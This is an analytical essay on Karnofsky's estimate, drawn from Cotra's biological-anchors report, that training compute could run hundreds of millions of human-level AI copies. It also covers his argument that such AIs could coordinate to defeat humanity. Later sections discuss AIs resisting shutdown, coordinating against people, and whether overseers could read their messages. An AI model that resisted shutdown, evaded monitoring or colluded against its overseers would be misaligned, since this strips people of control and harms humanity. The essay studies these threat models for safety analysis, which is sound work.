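# Cotra, Karnofsky and the estimate of hundreds of millions of AI copies

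## What Cotra's report assumes about training and running a transformative model

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a blog post on how AI could defeat humanity. He argued that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He took his figures for the computing power needed to create and run such an AI from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft of more than 200 pages on transformative AI (TAI) by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the same organisation.

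### Training and running

The AI models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by trial and error. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's 2021 lay summary of Cotra's report, uses the example of telling cats from dogs. The network guesses which animal is in each of a million labelled photos, and after each guess the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely next time. Running the model, also called inference, means using the trained network.

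A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The computation needed to train a model is measured in total FLOP. FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures how much hardware the model uses while it runs.

Training is expensive because the network has to process an enormous amount of material. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, processed 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra estimates would take a human about 3,000 years to read. Someone who uses the finished model to process one page pays only for that page. The computers used for training still exist when it ends, and the finished model is a file that its owner can copy.

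### What the report was for

Cotra wanted to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She defined it as AI with as much impact as the industrial revolution, and more specifically as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether that could plausibly happen within 10 to 20 years, as she explained to Daniel Filan in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). As a proxy for the arrival date, she used the year when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model that would bring about the change if many copies of it ran throughout the economy.

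Copies are therefore part of the definition, but the part of the report that works out training requirements doesn't include a count of them, and Cotra spoke to Filan of "many copies" without giving a figure. Karnofsky calculated the several hundred million from her inputs. A transformative model is also not quite the same as a human-level one. Cotra had in mind a "virtual human" who could do a remote worker's job as cheaply and quickly as the worker, but she told Filan that the actual model might be somewhat less capable than a person overall, superhuman at some tasks and with gaps elsewhere. Karnofsky assumes for simplicity that transformative and human-level models are the same.

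Cotra turned her estimate of training computation into a date by combining it with projections of better algorithms, cheaper hardware and bigger budgets. The median was about 2052, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing. Cotra rounded it to 2050, and two years later moved her own median to 2040.

Cotra released the report as a draft in the post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She described the estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread the report's graphics on social media, since the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She later told Filan that she never finished it because she was sick of working on it and because people she respected feared that a polished version would encourage more investment in AI capabilities.

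### The cost of running the model

Cotra starts from the human brain, which she puts at about 10^15 FLOP/s. The figure comes from a separate report that her colleague Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith's best-guess median for one type of brain model is around 10^15, but he warns that neuroscience has no consensus on the matter.

The central estimate is based on the brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons. The brain has something like 10^14 to 10^15 of them, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Neurons may also do complicated things internally, but there are roughly a thousand times fewer of them, so each would have to do more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to dominate the total. Many people think this account is too simple for so impressive an organ and suspect that it misses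 some computation. Carlsmith examined the candidates and judged most of them not very plausible. Cotra accepted his judgment, though she told Filan that other people's views would "vary a ton".

Cotra assumes that the transformative model uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times what the brain uses. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, or three to four words for a language model. Cotra uses this unit because computers can run the same model at different speeds. A system that used a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but also processed information a thousand times faster would still count as brain-sized.

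Cotra reached the factor of ten by combining two adjustments in opposite directions. The first reflects the tendency of human designs to be worse than evolved ones. Cameras are worse than eyes on size, resolution and manufacturing cost, and a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, one of the report's technical advisors, found that human-made artefacts typically use ten to a thousand times more energy than their natural counterparts. Cotra therefore assumed a penalty of about a hundred. She then divided by about ten, because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does. She treats the result as a rough estimate, with a wide distribution around it. It is a guess about the engineering of 2020, which she expected to improve.

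### The cost of training it

The training estimate multiplies three things:

Train FLOP = F × H × K P^α

- F is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second, the 10^16 above.
- H is the effective horizon length: how many subjective seconds the model must work through, on average, to get one useful piece of feedback.
- P is the number of parameters. Cotra derives it from F. Existing networks perform about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a model working at human speed might process between one input every ten seconds and ten every second. She settles on a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
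- K and α describe how the need for data grows with size. K P^α is the number of pieces of feedback that training requires. Her working values are K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

She tries the formula on a small case, a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. A person needs an hour or more of play, so H is 3,600 seconds. She guesses that the model must be larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with F at 10^11 and P at 3 × 10^9. The product is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at her price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which in her view explained why nobody had done it. (The line as printed raises F to the power 0.8 where P belongs. Only P gives her answer.)

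Because P depends on F, model size enters the formula twice. A model ten times larger uses ten times as much compute per subjective second, and with α at 0.8 it also needs about six times as many pieces of feedback. Training it therefore takes about sixty times as much compute, while running it takes only ten times as much. On these assumptions, the ratio of training compute to running compute rises as models grow.

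H is where the trouble lies. Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty and considers everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. For a language model guessing the next word, feedback comes at every word. A program that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft and then finds out whether it won gets one piece of feedback per ten minutes. A student who works on a hard problem for an hour before checking the back of the book gets one per hour, and an animal under natural selection gets one per lifetime. She splits the range into three bands and treats each tenfold step within a band as equally likely:

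- short horizon, from 1 second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds;
- medium horizon, from 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours;
- long horizon, from 12 days to 32 years, with a median of one year.

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from the fact that standard training is far less efficient than human learning. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players need a few years. A model that could transform the economy would have to learn new jobs on the fly about as efficiently as people do, and Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning procedure by hand. Training would have to produce it by selecting for models that learn well. Evolution selected for learning ability in animals over generations lasting months or years, and telling which of two models learns better might likewise take months of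 subjective time.

This could be too pessimistic for several reasons. Human overseers can reward steps that they expect to help later, much as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. Long chains of reasoning may break down into short steps that a model can practise separately, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around twenty minutes. Its quick tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

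Most realistic training would mix horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. In one simple model, Cotra assumes that a fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She had no strong grounds for preferring either fraction. According to Karnofsky, the technical reviewers found this treatment of tasks the most contentious part of the analysis.

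### Six anchors

The three horizon bands correspond to three of the report's six "biological anchors", quantities from nature used to estimate how much compute training would take. The other three are based on a human lifetime, the genome and the whole of evolution. All the figures in the table are for training with 2020 algorithms. The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor is roughly right, and the remaining 10% is her probability that even the evolution anchor is too low.

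| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about age 32, scaled up a thousandfold | 10^28, after adjustment | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network ten times the brain, with feedback every 32 seconds or so | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The same running cost, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
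| Medium horizon | A network ten times the brain, with feedback every 8.8 hours or so | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A network ten times the brain, with feedback every year or so | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The lifetime figure starts with a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, which comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied that by about a thousand, partly because existing models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She then ruled out anything below the 10^23 FLOP used for AlphaStar and gave less weight to values up to 10^27, arguing that if so little were enough, some company would already have done it. That raised the median to 10^28. People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that this dismissed their view in advance. Cotra told Filan that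 she was sort of ruling their view out, though not absolutely.

At the other end, the evolution anchor multiplies 10^21 creatures alive at any time by 10^4 FLOP/s each, roughly the computation of a nematode worm, and by 10^16 seconds. Cotra says she spent the least time on this anchor.

Multiplying the central inputs by hand gives about 2 × 10^32, 2 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^38 FLOP for the short, medium and long horizons. Cotra's medians come from a simulation that draws the inputs from distributions, and they are lower than those products, by a factor of twenty at the short horizon and two at the long. Epoch AI lists 10^32 for the short horizon, ten times her median, and 10^37 for the long horizon, a tenth of her median. These discrepancies are small compared with the spread of the whole estimate, which covers about 22 orders of magnitude.

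In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky accepted most of the complaints he had heard about Cotra's report. He granted that its method treats computing power as the only major obstacle to transformative AI and brute-force trial and error as the way to build it, and that both assumptions are probably wrong. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major factor and arrive at a best guess, Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. Karnofsky used it to set limits on reasonable opinion: at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He could sympathise with someone who put the chance by 2036 at 40 or 50%, but not with anyone who put it higher than that or below 10%.

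Large errors in the inputs change the estimated date relatively little. According to Epoch AI, algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and budgets double every two years. As long as all three trends last, a tenfold error in the horizon length shifts the year when training becomes affordable by only about two and a half years. The same error changes the number of copies that the training hardware could run by a factor of ten.

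## How Karnofsky gets several hundred million copies, and what moves the number

Karnofsky's whole calculation fits into one footnote of Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the 2022 post on his blog. He assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run at human speed. Dividing the first number by the second gives the time for which the training compute could run the finished model:

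10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to 317 million years of running one copy, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. That is equivalent to running 300 million copies for one year. In the main text, he gives the figure more loosely as "several hundred million".

Karnofsky imagines a single AI system produced by one massive training run. He points out that Cotra's report doesn't literally predict this, but reading it this way keeps the example concrete and simple.

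### Why he chose these inputs

Both inputs follow from the date Karnofsky chose. He wanted to picture a world in which AI arrives fairly soon, and he picked 2036 because he thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by then. For AI to arrive that early, a developer has to be able to afford the training by that date.

Karnofsky assumes a training run of 10^30 FLOP in 2036. According to his Cold Takes footnote, that is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of the compute available for a training run that year. He also assumes that training needs less compute than in Cotra's typical case. Even if her short-horizon anchor is right, 10^30 FLOP is only at roughly its 30th percentile, which means there is about a 30% chance that this would be enough. For the compute needed to run the model, he used a value that he describes as about a tenth of her central estimate and well within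 its error bars.

He presents 300 million as a low figure, adding that a later date or Cotra's central assumptions would make the count larger.

### What a copy-year measures

A copy-year is one copy of the model running at human speed for one year. With Karnofsky's figure for the computing needed to run a copy, that takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Copy-years measure an amount of computing, so the number of copies that 300 million copy-years can run at the same time also depends on how fast the computers work. That speed depends on how long training took.

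If the training run lasted a year, the same machines could run about 317 million copies at once. A 100-day run would require faster machines to do the same 10^30 operations, and those machines could run more than a billion copies at once. After a three-year run, the figure would be a little over 100 million. The owner can also keep the copies running after they have used as much compute as training did, for as long as the hardware lasts and someone pays for the electricity. The "year each" in Karnofsky's sentence only makes the two amounts of compute equal.

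The owner could also choose fewer, faster copies. The compute for 317 million copies at human speed would run 32 million copies at ten times human speed, if the hardware allows it. Cotra expects training with long horizons to run thousands of forward passes (trips of an input through the network) per second, far more than human speed requires, because the training would otherwise take too many years. A developer who managed that in training could presumably do it afterwards. Karnofsky also allows for larger or smaller versions of the model, and assumes that whatever mix the owner picks will get at least as much done as several hundred million human-like copies.

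The estimate relies heavily on cheap hardware. At Cotra's 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, Karnofsky's training run would cost $10 trillion. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the same run would cost about $120 billion in 2036, and running one copy for a year would cost less than $400.

### Checking the inputs against Cotra's report

Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. That is a tenth of Cotra's estimate for the human brain and a hundredth of her estimate for the model, 10^16 FLOP/s, which is the relevant comparison here. He may have mixed up the two estimates, since the footnote doesn't otherwise explain the gap.

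That doesn't make 10^14 unreasonable. Cotra allowed for an error of about three orders of magnitude in either direction when she compared the model with the brain, and better engineering could lower her 10^16 a lot by 2036. Karnofsky's two inputs are also compatible with each other. In Cotra's formula, a model that runs on 10^14 FLOP/s and takes 10^30 FLOP to train would get useful feedback about every nine minutes, which is within her short-horizon band. But someone who accepts his training figure and her running figure gets 3 million copy-years instead of 300 million, each costing about $37,000 at the 2036 price, which is comparable to a salary.

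Karnofsky remarked that central assumptions would raise the count. Neither he nor Cotra published the counts needed to check this, but they can be calculated by dividing her median training estimates by 10^16. The first row of the table is Karnofsky's own calculation. The other rows come from dividing rounded figures, so they are rough.

| Case | FLOP to train | FLOP/s to run one copy | Copy-years |
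|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's footnote | 10^30 | 10^14 | 300 million |
| Karnofsky's training figure with Cotra's running figure | 10^30 | 10^16 | 3 million |
| Compute available in 2036, as Karnofsky reports it | 10^29 | 10^16 | 300,000 |
| Short horizon, median | 10^31 | 10^16 | 32 million |
| Medium horizon, median | 3 × 10^34 | 10^16 | 95 billion |
| Long horizon, median | 10^38 | 10^16 | 320 trillion |

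Karnofsky's remark holds for the medium and long horizons, which give far more than 300 million copies, but not for the short horizon, the anchor he used to justify his training figure, whose central values give about a tenth of his count. Cotra put 45% of her probability on the medium and long horizons and another 20% on the genome and evolution anchors, which also give far more than 300 million, so the remark holds for her report as a whole.

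The estimate of several hundred million copies doesn't hold for the scenario Karnofsky asked readers to imagine, in which AI arrives around 2036. If a developer then had the 10^29 FLOP that Cotra expected, and the model needed the 10^16 FLOP/s that she expected, the result would be 300,000 copy-years. Karnofsky compares 300 million copies to more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, so 300,000 would be comparable to the workforce of one large company. The higher counts come from scenarios in which training needs so much compute that nobody can afford it until much later.

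In those later worlds, the count also depends on how algorithms have improved, because Cotra's medians assume the algorithms of 2020. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for medium-horizon training by a factor of a hundred. If they do this by letting the model learn from a hundredth of the experience, the 95 billion copy-years shrink to about one billion. But if the savings come from a model that takes a hundredth of the compute to run, the count stays the same, because each copy needs less compute too.

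### Copies and training experience

The reason is visible in Cotra's formula for training compute, F × H × K P^α. Running one copy for one subjective second costs F, so dividing training compute by F gives the number of seconds for which it could run a copy:

(F × H × K P^α) ÷ F = H × K P^α

F cancels, leaving the total subjective time of training. The compute used for training can therefore run the finished model for the same amount of subjective time. If training takes a million subjective years, the developer has enough compute for a million copy-years.

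Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copy-years amounts to assuming that the first human-level AI will need about 300 million years of experience to learn what it knows. If it instead learned as fast as a person, in the 32 years of Cotra's lifetime anchor, its developer would have only enough compute to run 32 copies for a year. The population in Karnofsky's argument is so large because neural networks need far more experience to learn than people do.

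GPT-3, for example, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. The compute used to train it could therefore have run about 3,000 copies for a year at human reading speed.

In practice, the computer could have run the model for longer, because a training step takes about three times as much computation as a running step. A running step is one forward pass through the network. A training step also compares the output with the right answer, then works backwards through the network to find out how to change each parameter. This backward part takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Including the factor of three raises GPT-3's figure to about 9,000 copy-years. Cotra's formula as written leaves it out, but it matters little next to the other uncertainties.

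Systems that learned from games had more experience than GPT-3. OpenAI's Dota program went through 7,000 subjective years, according to Cotra. Karnofsky's 300 million years is about 750 times AlphaStar's 400,000 and 100,000 times GPT-3's total. (With the factor of three, 100 million years of experience would be enough to give the same count.)

The cancellation also changes what happens when a model takes less compute to run. If the training compute is fixed, cutting the compute per copy to a tenth gives ten times as many copies. This is how Karnofsky's low figure for running compute raises his total, and it's the right calculation for a developer who finds a way to run an existing model with less compute. But if human-level AI can be a tenth of the size that Cotra expected, her formula cuts the training compute to about a sixtieth. Human-level AI would then arrive sooner, but the compute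 used to train it would run only about a sixth as many copies.

### Running out of text

A commenter on Karnofsky's post doubted that training a model could take so much more compute than running it, but mostly accepted the claim after checking it against language models, without using any biology. Language models typically go through most of their training text once. The compute used for training could therefore generate about as much text as the training set contained, within a factor of ten depending on the hardware and how the developer runs the model. GPT-3 was trained on a significant fraction of the text on the internet, so the same amount of compute would produce roughly another internet's worth of text. The commenter thought this would already be a big deal if GPT-3 were anywhere near human level.

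But this view also suggested a limit on the number of copies. In Cotra's formula, the count keeps growing with the size of the model, but language models learn from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. The commenter guessed that developers could find at most 100 to 1,000 times more text than they already had. Collecting more web pages could provide up to 10 times more, and technology companies' private emails and documents could multiply that by another 10 to 100 times. Compute could grow more, perhaps 10 to 100 times from higher spending and another 1,000 times from better hardware by 2036. Developers would then spend the extra compute on larger models trained on much the same text, so the number of copies would rise for a few years and level off, while each copy kept getting better.

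A thousand times GPT-3's training text would be 300 trillion tokens, or about 3 million years of reading. Even with the factor of three for training steps, that gives 9 million copy-years, about a thirtieth of Karnofsky's figure. His count would have been too high if progress toward human-level AI had kept relying on models that read human text once.

The part of this forecast that concerns natural text has held up well. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis of the limits on AI scaling, puts the training sets of two 2025 models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, at 36 and 40 trillion tokens, which is 120 to 130 times as many as GPT-3 had. It calculates that a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion unfiltered tokens from before 2023.

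Repeating text postpones the limit somewhat. The commenter had suggested training on the same text more than ten times as one way around it, and another reader objected that the model would memorise the text. A 2023 experiment that *Slowdown After 2028* cites found that going over the same text about five times works nearly as well as having five times as much new text, and that up to 15 passes still help somewhat. Five passes over a set like Llama 4 Scout's come to 200 trillion tokens, or 2 million years of reading, which is still far short of 300 million years.

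The other exceptions matter more. The commenter gave only 30% odds that synthetic data (training material that a computer generates) or many repetitions would make a big difference, but considered it more likely if the field moved back towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The field has since done so. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have put a great deal of compute into having language models attempt mathematics and programming problems, checking the answers automatically and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The model writes its own training material in the process. The second reader had also asked how generated text could contain more information than the program that generated it. Here at least some of the new information comes from the check, which identifies the attempts that worked.

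A model that learns this way can keep gaining experience for as long as its developer has compute and suitable problems. AlphaStar showed this in 2019, when it gained over a hundred times as much experience from a single video game as GPT-3 gained from its training. A shortage of human text is therefore no longer a good reason to expect the number of copies to level off. The number still might not reach 300 million, because it depends on how much of this practice a human-level model needs, and many kinds of work can't be checked automatically.

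Reinforcement learning has also made it harder to say how much compute one copy needs. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts the argument that models trained this way manage harder tasks in large part because they make good use of longer outputs, including written reasoning and calls to other software. Each extra token uses compute every time the model does the task. For GPT-3, Cotra could treat three or four tokens as one second of a person's reading. If a newer model has to write ten times as many tokens to do one second of human work, the same compute supports a tenth as many human-equivalent workers. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of any given level of ability falls fast, so the first model to reach human level could be expensive to run and a later one with the same ability much cheaper.

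### Training more to run for less

Developers can also choose, within limits, how to divide compute between training a model and running it. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a laboratory that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) to train a model and expects to use 100 to run it for its users. Suppose that ten times as much training compute lets the laboratory run an equally good model with a tenth of the compute. It then uses 10 zettaFLOP for training and 10 for running, so its total falls from 101 to 20. The number of copies that the training compute could run rises a hundredfold, because there is ten times as much training compute and each copy needs a tenth as much compute to run.

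Epoch AI concludes that the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance generally involves spending about as much on training a model as on running it. Karnofsky compares the same two quantities when he asks how many copies the training compute could run. He presents the number of copies as a consequence of how much training human-level AI needs, but if Epoch AI is right, it also depends on demand. A company that expects customers for hundreds of millions of copy-years has a reason to train its model for longer to make each copy cheaper to run.

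## How Karnofsky argues from the number of copies to the defeat of humanity

Karnofsky counted copies to argue that AI could be dangerous without being smarter than people. The usual argument relied on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a system with "cognitive superpowers" that improves its own design, manipulates people and invents overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky expected many readers to find that argument convincing. For everyone else, he assumed AIs about as capable as humans and asked what they could do if there were enough of them.

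When Karnofsky says AIs could defeat humanity, he means they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. In the Cold Takes post, he considers only whether they could do this if they tried, and leaves whether and why they would try to later posts. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He thinks it matters whether such AIs could succeed, even to someone who doubts that supposition, because very few things could end civilisation if they tried, and people who plan to build one should have to explain why it wouldn't be dangerous.

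Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. AIs with human-like planning and research skills coordinate against humanity. (Karnofsky assumes this for the sake of argument.)
2. Whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year.
3. That population can grow into the billions.
4. People can't count on being able to switch the AIs off.
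5. A population with human-level skills that is about as large as humanity, or larger, could defeat humanity if it tried.
6. So AI could defeat humanity even if no single AI is smarter than a person.

Only the number of copies comes from Cotra's report. Karnofsky supports the rest with analogies and informal reasoning.

### From hundreds of millions to billions

Several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. They would also equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion. An initial 300 million copies would have to double about four times to match that population.

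The gap is smaller when measured in working hours. A copy that runs day and night for a year works about 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so 300 million copies would do the work of about 1.3 billion full-time employees. Two more doublings would close the gap.

Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow in two ways, one of which is that copies earn money to buy or rent more hardware. He thinks each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, software engineer or quantitative trader. At the 2036 running cost that his figures imply, a copy that earned $100,000 a year could pay for at least 250 more. With Cotra's figure for running compute, it could pay for fewer than three. Neither rate would last, because hundreds of millions of new traders and engineers would push down the pay for their own work, and their owners would bid up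 the price of chips.

The other source is research that reduces the compute each copy needs. Karnofsky explained this more fully in a podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). For most of history, more people meant more ideas, which produced more resources, which supported more people, so growth kept accelerating. This stopped a couple of hundred years ago, when people no longer used extra wealth to have more children. AI could restart the loop, because a developer can turn money directly into more AIs. If the AIs find a way to run on half the compute, the same hardware can run twice as many of them, and all of them can look for the next improvement.

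Whether progress becomes explosive depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of the population takes less time than the last if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, and more time if efficiency less than doubles. Karnofsky was still thinking through an analysis of this by the researcher Tom Davidson, but saw "at least a decent chance" of explosive progress. He expected the need for experiments and construction to slow some fields more than others.

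### Objections and replies

Karnofsky's argument assumes that the AIs have no bodies. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those people, and that we should therefore worry about the AIs, which could also act through human allies and remotely operated machines.

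A commenter on the Cold Takes post raised a harder version of this objection. If the AIs got rid of people, they would need robots to keep the power plants running. The commenter guessed that even a minimal economy would take many thousands of humanoid robots, and perhaps a million, and thought existing robots were far from good enough. Another reader replied that the AIs could run on existing chips and machines for years while they built up the rest. Extra copies might speed up robot design, but somebody would still have to manufacture the robots.

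Karnofsky considers the objection that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems might keep each other in check. He finds this reasonable as a response to many stories about AI, but says it doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against us. In that case, the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of people. This reply depends entirely on the AIs cooperating. If they stay loyal to different owners, large populations of AIs would oppose each other.

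Karnofsky guesses that there would be some warning signs, but doubts that people could act on them in time, since civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, and people still go from "not fighting" to "fighting" quickly when they see a chance to win. One reader objected that civil wars involve many competing interests, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so have reason to resist it together, though the reader admitted that humanity's record on global problems isn't flawless. Another commenter compared the AIs to slaves, whose revolts have usually failed, and expected the AIs' owners to take obvious precautions. Karnofsky preferred to compare a takeover to collisions between whole populations, which have often been disastrous for the losing side.

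People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he concludes that a large population of them would probably find some way to become safe from shutdown, especially if the AIs that people were relying on for help were part of the effort. He calls his account of how this might happen speculative. The estimated number of copies does little to support that account, because control of the hardware matters more here than the number of AIs running on it.

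### Would the AIs work together?

Another reader asked why anyone should expect the AIs to coordinate. The reader accepted that AIs from the same system might share a goal, but argued that if powerful AIs pursued their goals to extremes, even a small difference in those goals might break up the cooperation, and fierce competition at an early stage could give people time to react. Karnofsky replied that the question was outside the scope of the post and had no clear answer. He thought it at least reasonably likely that AIs would have many goals in common, or would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans, if developers trained them all in very similar ways. Elsewhere in the comments, he wrote that he would feel "extremely nervous" if safety depended on hostile AIs failing to team up because their goals differed.

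AIs that wanted to cooperate would still have to trust each other. Karnofsky had suggested that they could email one another. A commenter on the Cold Takes post asked whether the overseers could read those emails too, and whether a person could pose as an AI and ask about the plans. The commenter expected companies to use AI to oversee their own AIs, and thought that every proposed way for AIs to establish trust would also help people find out what the AIs intend. Karnofsky answered that the commenter was counting on powerful alignment techniques (methods of making AIs act as their developers intend), which experts don't agree will exist. The commenter denied relying on such techniques.

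I would be wrong to treat this as settled by either side's general point, because it bears differently on different AIs.

The objection is weaker for copies of a single model, because they could often predict each other's choices without exchanging messages. Models from rival companies would have to build trust from scratch, through channels their overseers might be watching.

### The same year with rival governments

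*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response to Karnofsky's post, keeps his date and adds a contest between an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc. The author expects the first developer's monopoly to last only 6 to 24 months, and expects governments to direct and pay for much of the work. The leading bloc would hurry to use its AIs to gain territory, resources and military strength. The other bloc would have strong reasons to catch up or, failing that, to destroy the leader's advantage. The author mainly concludes that this could lead to chaos, in which people coordinate even worse than usual and are more exposed to a later AI takeover. Governments might also guard their AI sites so heavily against rivals that the AIs inside became hard to oversee.

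The author doubts that anyone could put hundreds of millions of AIs to good use so quickly. A manager who suddenly received a million new staff would have to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy. Directing a thousand robots in a mine is fairly easy, but a thousand office workers have to do their tasks in the right order without getting in each other's way. Research may be easier to divide up, and more capable AIs could supervise the others. Even then, new products have to go through trials and regulatory approval, which could take longer than the monopoly lasts.

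The author also finds the feedback loop underspecified. Inventions bring in money only after investors or customers pay for them, and turning that money into chips and power plants takes more time and keeps people involved. Nor is it clear why an owner would buy more AIs instead of better ones. The author mostly agrees with Karnofsky about coordination. Developers would train the AIs to work in teams, which should give them good models of each other, so misaligned AIs would have "a decent chance" of working together. The author finds a takeover plausible but doesn't consider the huge number of copies critical to it.

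### How many copies are enough?

Matching humanity in numbers would take billions of copies, so even Karnofsky's 300 million would have to grow. Other parts of the argument require far fewer. Cotra's central expectations for 2036 imply 300,000 copies, many times the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ, and that could be enough to start the research loop. Avoiding shutdown depends more on skill and access than on numbers, and a small group should find it easier to coordinate than a large one.

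Karnofsky thinks a world with few human-level AIs could in many ways be more dangerous, because an AI that copied itself would have little competition for server space. If he is right, the eventual number of copies depends on how much hardware the world has and how much of it each copy uses, while the training run determines only the starting number.

The starting point still affects how much time people have. To reach 5 billion, 300 million copies have to double about four times and 300,000 about fourteen times. If each doubling took six months, the first would take about two years and the second about seven. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he wouldn't be very worried if AI spent a decade slightly below human level, a decade at about that level and another slightly above it, since people could adapt as they went. On that view, a lower count weakens the argument mainly by giving people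 more time to adapt.

### Copies compared with people

A million copies of one model have the same blind spots, so a mistake that one copy misses is likely to get past the others too. Someone who finds an input that confuses one copy can use it against all of them. Human institutions benefit from people who know different things and disagree, so a million copies are not equivalent to a million different people.

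Copies also have advantages that people lack. A developer can train one copy in a new skill and give the improvement to the others almost at once, whereas each human engineer has to learn the job separately. The developer can also train groups of copies for different specialities. One commenter on the Cold Takes post suggested that a million copies with shared knowledge would amount to a single AI, more like a hive mind than a population.

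This creates a tension in Karnofsky's argument, because near-identical copies are the most likely to share goals but add less to each other's abilities. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who wanted a powerful army of AIs would make them diverse, and that this diversity is a reason to doubt that they would all turn against people together. Specialised versions of one model might avoid part of the problem if the extra training changed their skills but left their goals much the same, though nobody in the exchange had evidence on whether it would.

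### Later versions of the argument

By 2023, Karnofsky was making the argument without the figure of several hundred million copies. In the interview with Robert Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin described the mechanism as a "population explosion", in which 99% of the thoughts on Earth might eventually happen inside AIs, and Karnofsky agreed. He said one could make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming AI never becomes smarter than a human. But he now described the AIs as equal to the most capable humans, a higher standard than in the 2022 post, where they could do what a remote worker can do. He also allowed that early AIs might coordinate badly, fail to reliably overcome people and end up cooperating with them.

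Karnofsky gave coordination more weight in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, after he had joined the AI company Anthropic. Asked whether superhuman AI could take over, he guessed that many of the obstacles would come from difficulty coordinating, for instance between AIs at different companies. He still expected serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

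Karnofsky also saw the human-level stage as an opportunity. If people could make a takeover very hard at that point, they could get useful work out of the AIs before much more capable ones arrived. A few months might yield "millions of person-years" of work, including research on how to make later systems safe. A few million copies working around the clock for three months would do that much.

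## How critics and later estimates changed the count

Karnofsky said little about who would pay to run the copies once training was over, and readers soon asked.

### Compute for running the copies

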